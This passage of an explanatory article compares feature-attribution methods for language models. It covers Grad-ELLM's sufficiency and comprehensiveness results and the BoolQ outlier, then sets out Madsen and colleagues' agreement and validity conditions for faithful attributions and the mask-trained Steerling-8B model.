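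The Grad-ELLM paper compared eight methods and random scores on Llama and Mistral, using three classification datasets and two datasets of generated text. One of the eight was the paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients at every generated word. On average, all eight beat random scores on sufficiency, but none was clearly best.

The results for comprehensiveness were weaker. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models. It averaged 0.919 on one, against 0.779 for random scores, and 0.520 on the other, against 0.499. But the larger lead comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where it scored 2.4. A score above 1 means the altered text moved the prediction further than a blank input did. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on that model is 0.550, behind raw attention at 0.567 and value zeroing, a removal method, at 0.568. On short movie-review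 sentences, random scores ranked first on one model and second on the other.

In Huang and Chan's curves for those sentences, most methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. They couldn't tell whether the model needs much of the surrounding text to do the task at all or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that zeroed vectors may be unlike any input the model gets from normal text. Their correction makes the comparison between methods fairer but doesn't make the model's response to missing words more meaningful.

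### Training the model on missing inputs

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, start from this last problem. They argue that most models have never learned what a missing input means, so their outputs for partial inputs may say little about how they use complete ones. Their definition of faithfulness has two conditions for a chosen set of changes to the input:

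- **Agreement.** The attribution has to predict the effect of each change before anyone runs it. If the output changes by $\Delta$ and the scores predict $\hat\Delta$, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta|$ must not exceed a chosen tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model's training must have included such changes or otherwise prepared the model for them.

By this standard, a gradient usually fails on agreement because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while the user wants to know what happens when a word is removed. Methods such as SHAP and occlusion fail on validity if they replace the removed feature with a value the model never saw in training. The benchmark's removal tests have the same problem because they use classifiers as released, whereas ViT Shapley used a copy fine-tuned on masked images.

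Madsen and colleagues built these conditions into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model is trained to reconstruct texts in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the words, from almost none to all of them. It therefore learns that the mask token means there is no information at that position. A word's attribution is its leave-one-out score, the fall in the output when the mask token replaces the word.

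For single words, this score satisfies agreement by definition, since it is the measured effect of removing the word. Agreement can fail when several words are removed together. In the "not bad" example, the two leave-one-out scores add up to 1.8, but removing both words lowers the output by only 0.4. An attribution can therefore be faithful for some sets of removals and not for others, so a claim of faithfulness has to state which removals it covers.

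Validity is also a matter of degree. The original classifiers in the ViT Shapley study still performed well with a few patches missing, so small removals can be informative even without special training. Training with random masks may not prepare a model for a deletion test that removes a whole object, because random masks rarely leave such holes. A model trained on masks also learns to predict missing words from their neighbors, so a word that is easy to predict gets a low score even if the model relies on it when it is present.

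The reported loss in performance is modest. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark performance came within roughly 10% of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also tested smaller models across a thousandfold range of computation and found a small, fixed penalty that did not grow with scale. But that penalty comes from a separate component, which divides the output among human-readable concepts and makes up 4% of the parameters. A removal test needs only the masked training, so the penalty doesn't measure how much performance a model loses by being trained to make the test valid.

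For a model already in use, developers would have to train a replacement or fine-tune the model on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give weaker guarantees. The test would also evaluate the fine-tuned model instead of the one that made the original predictions.
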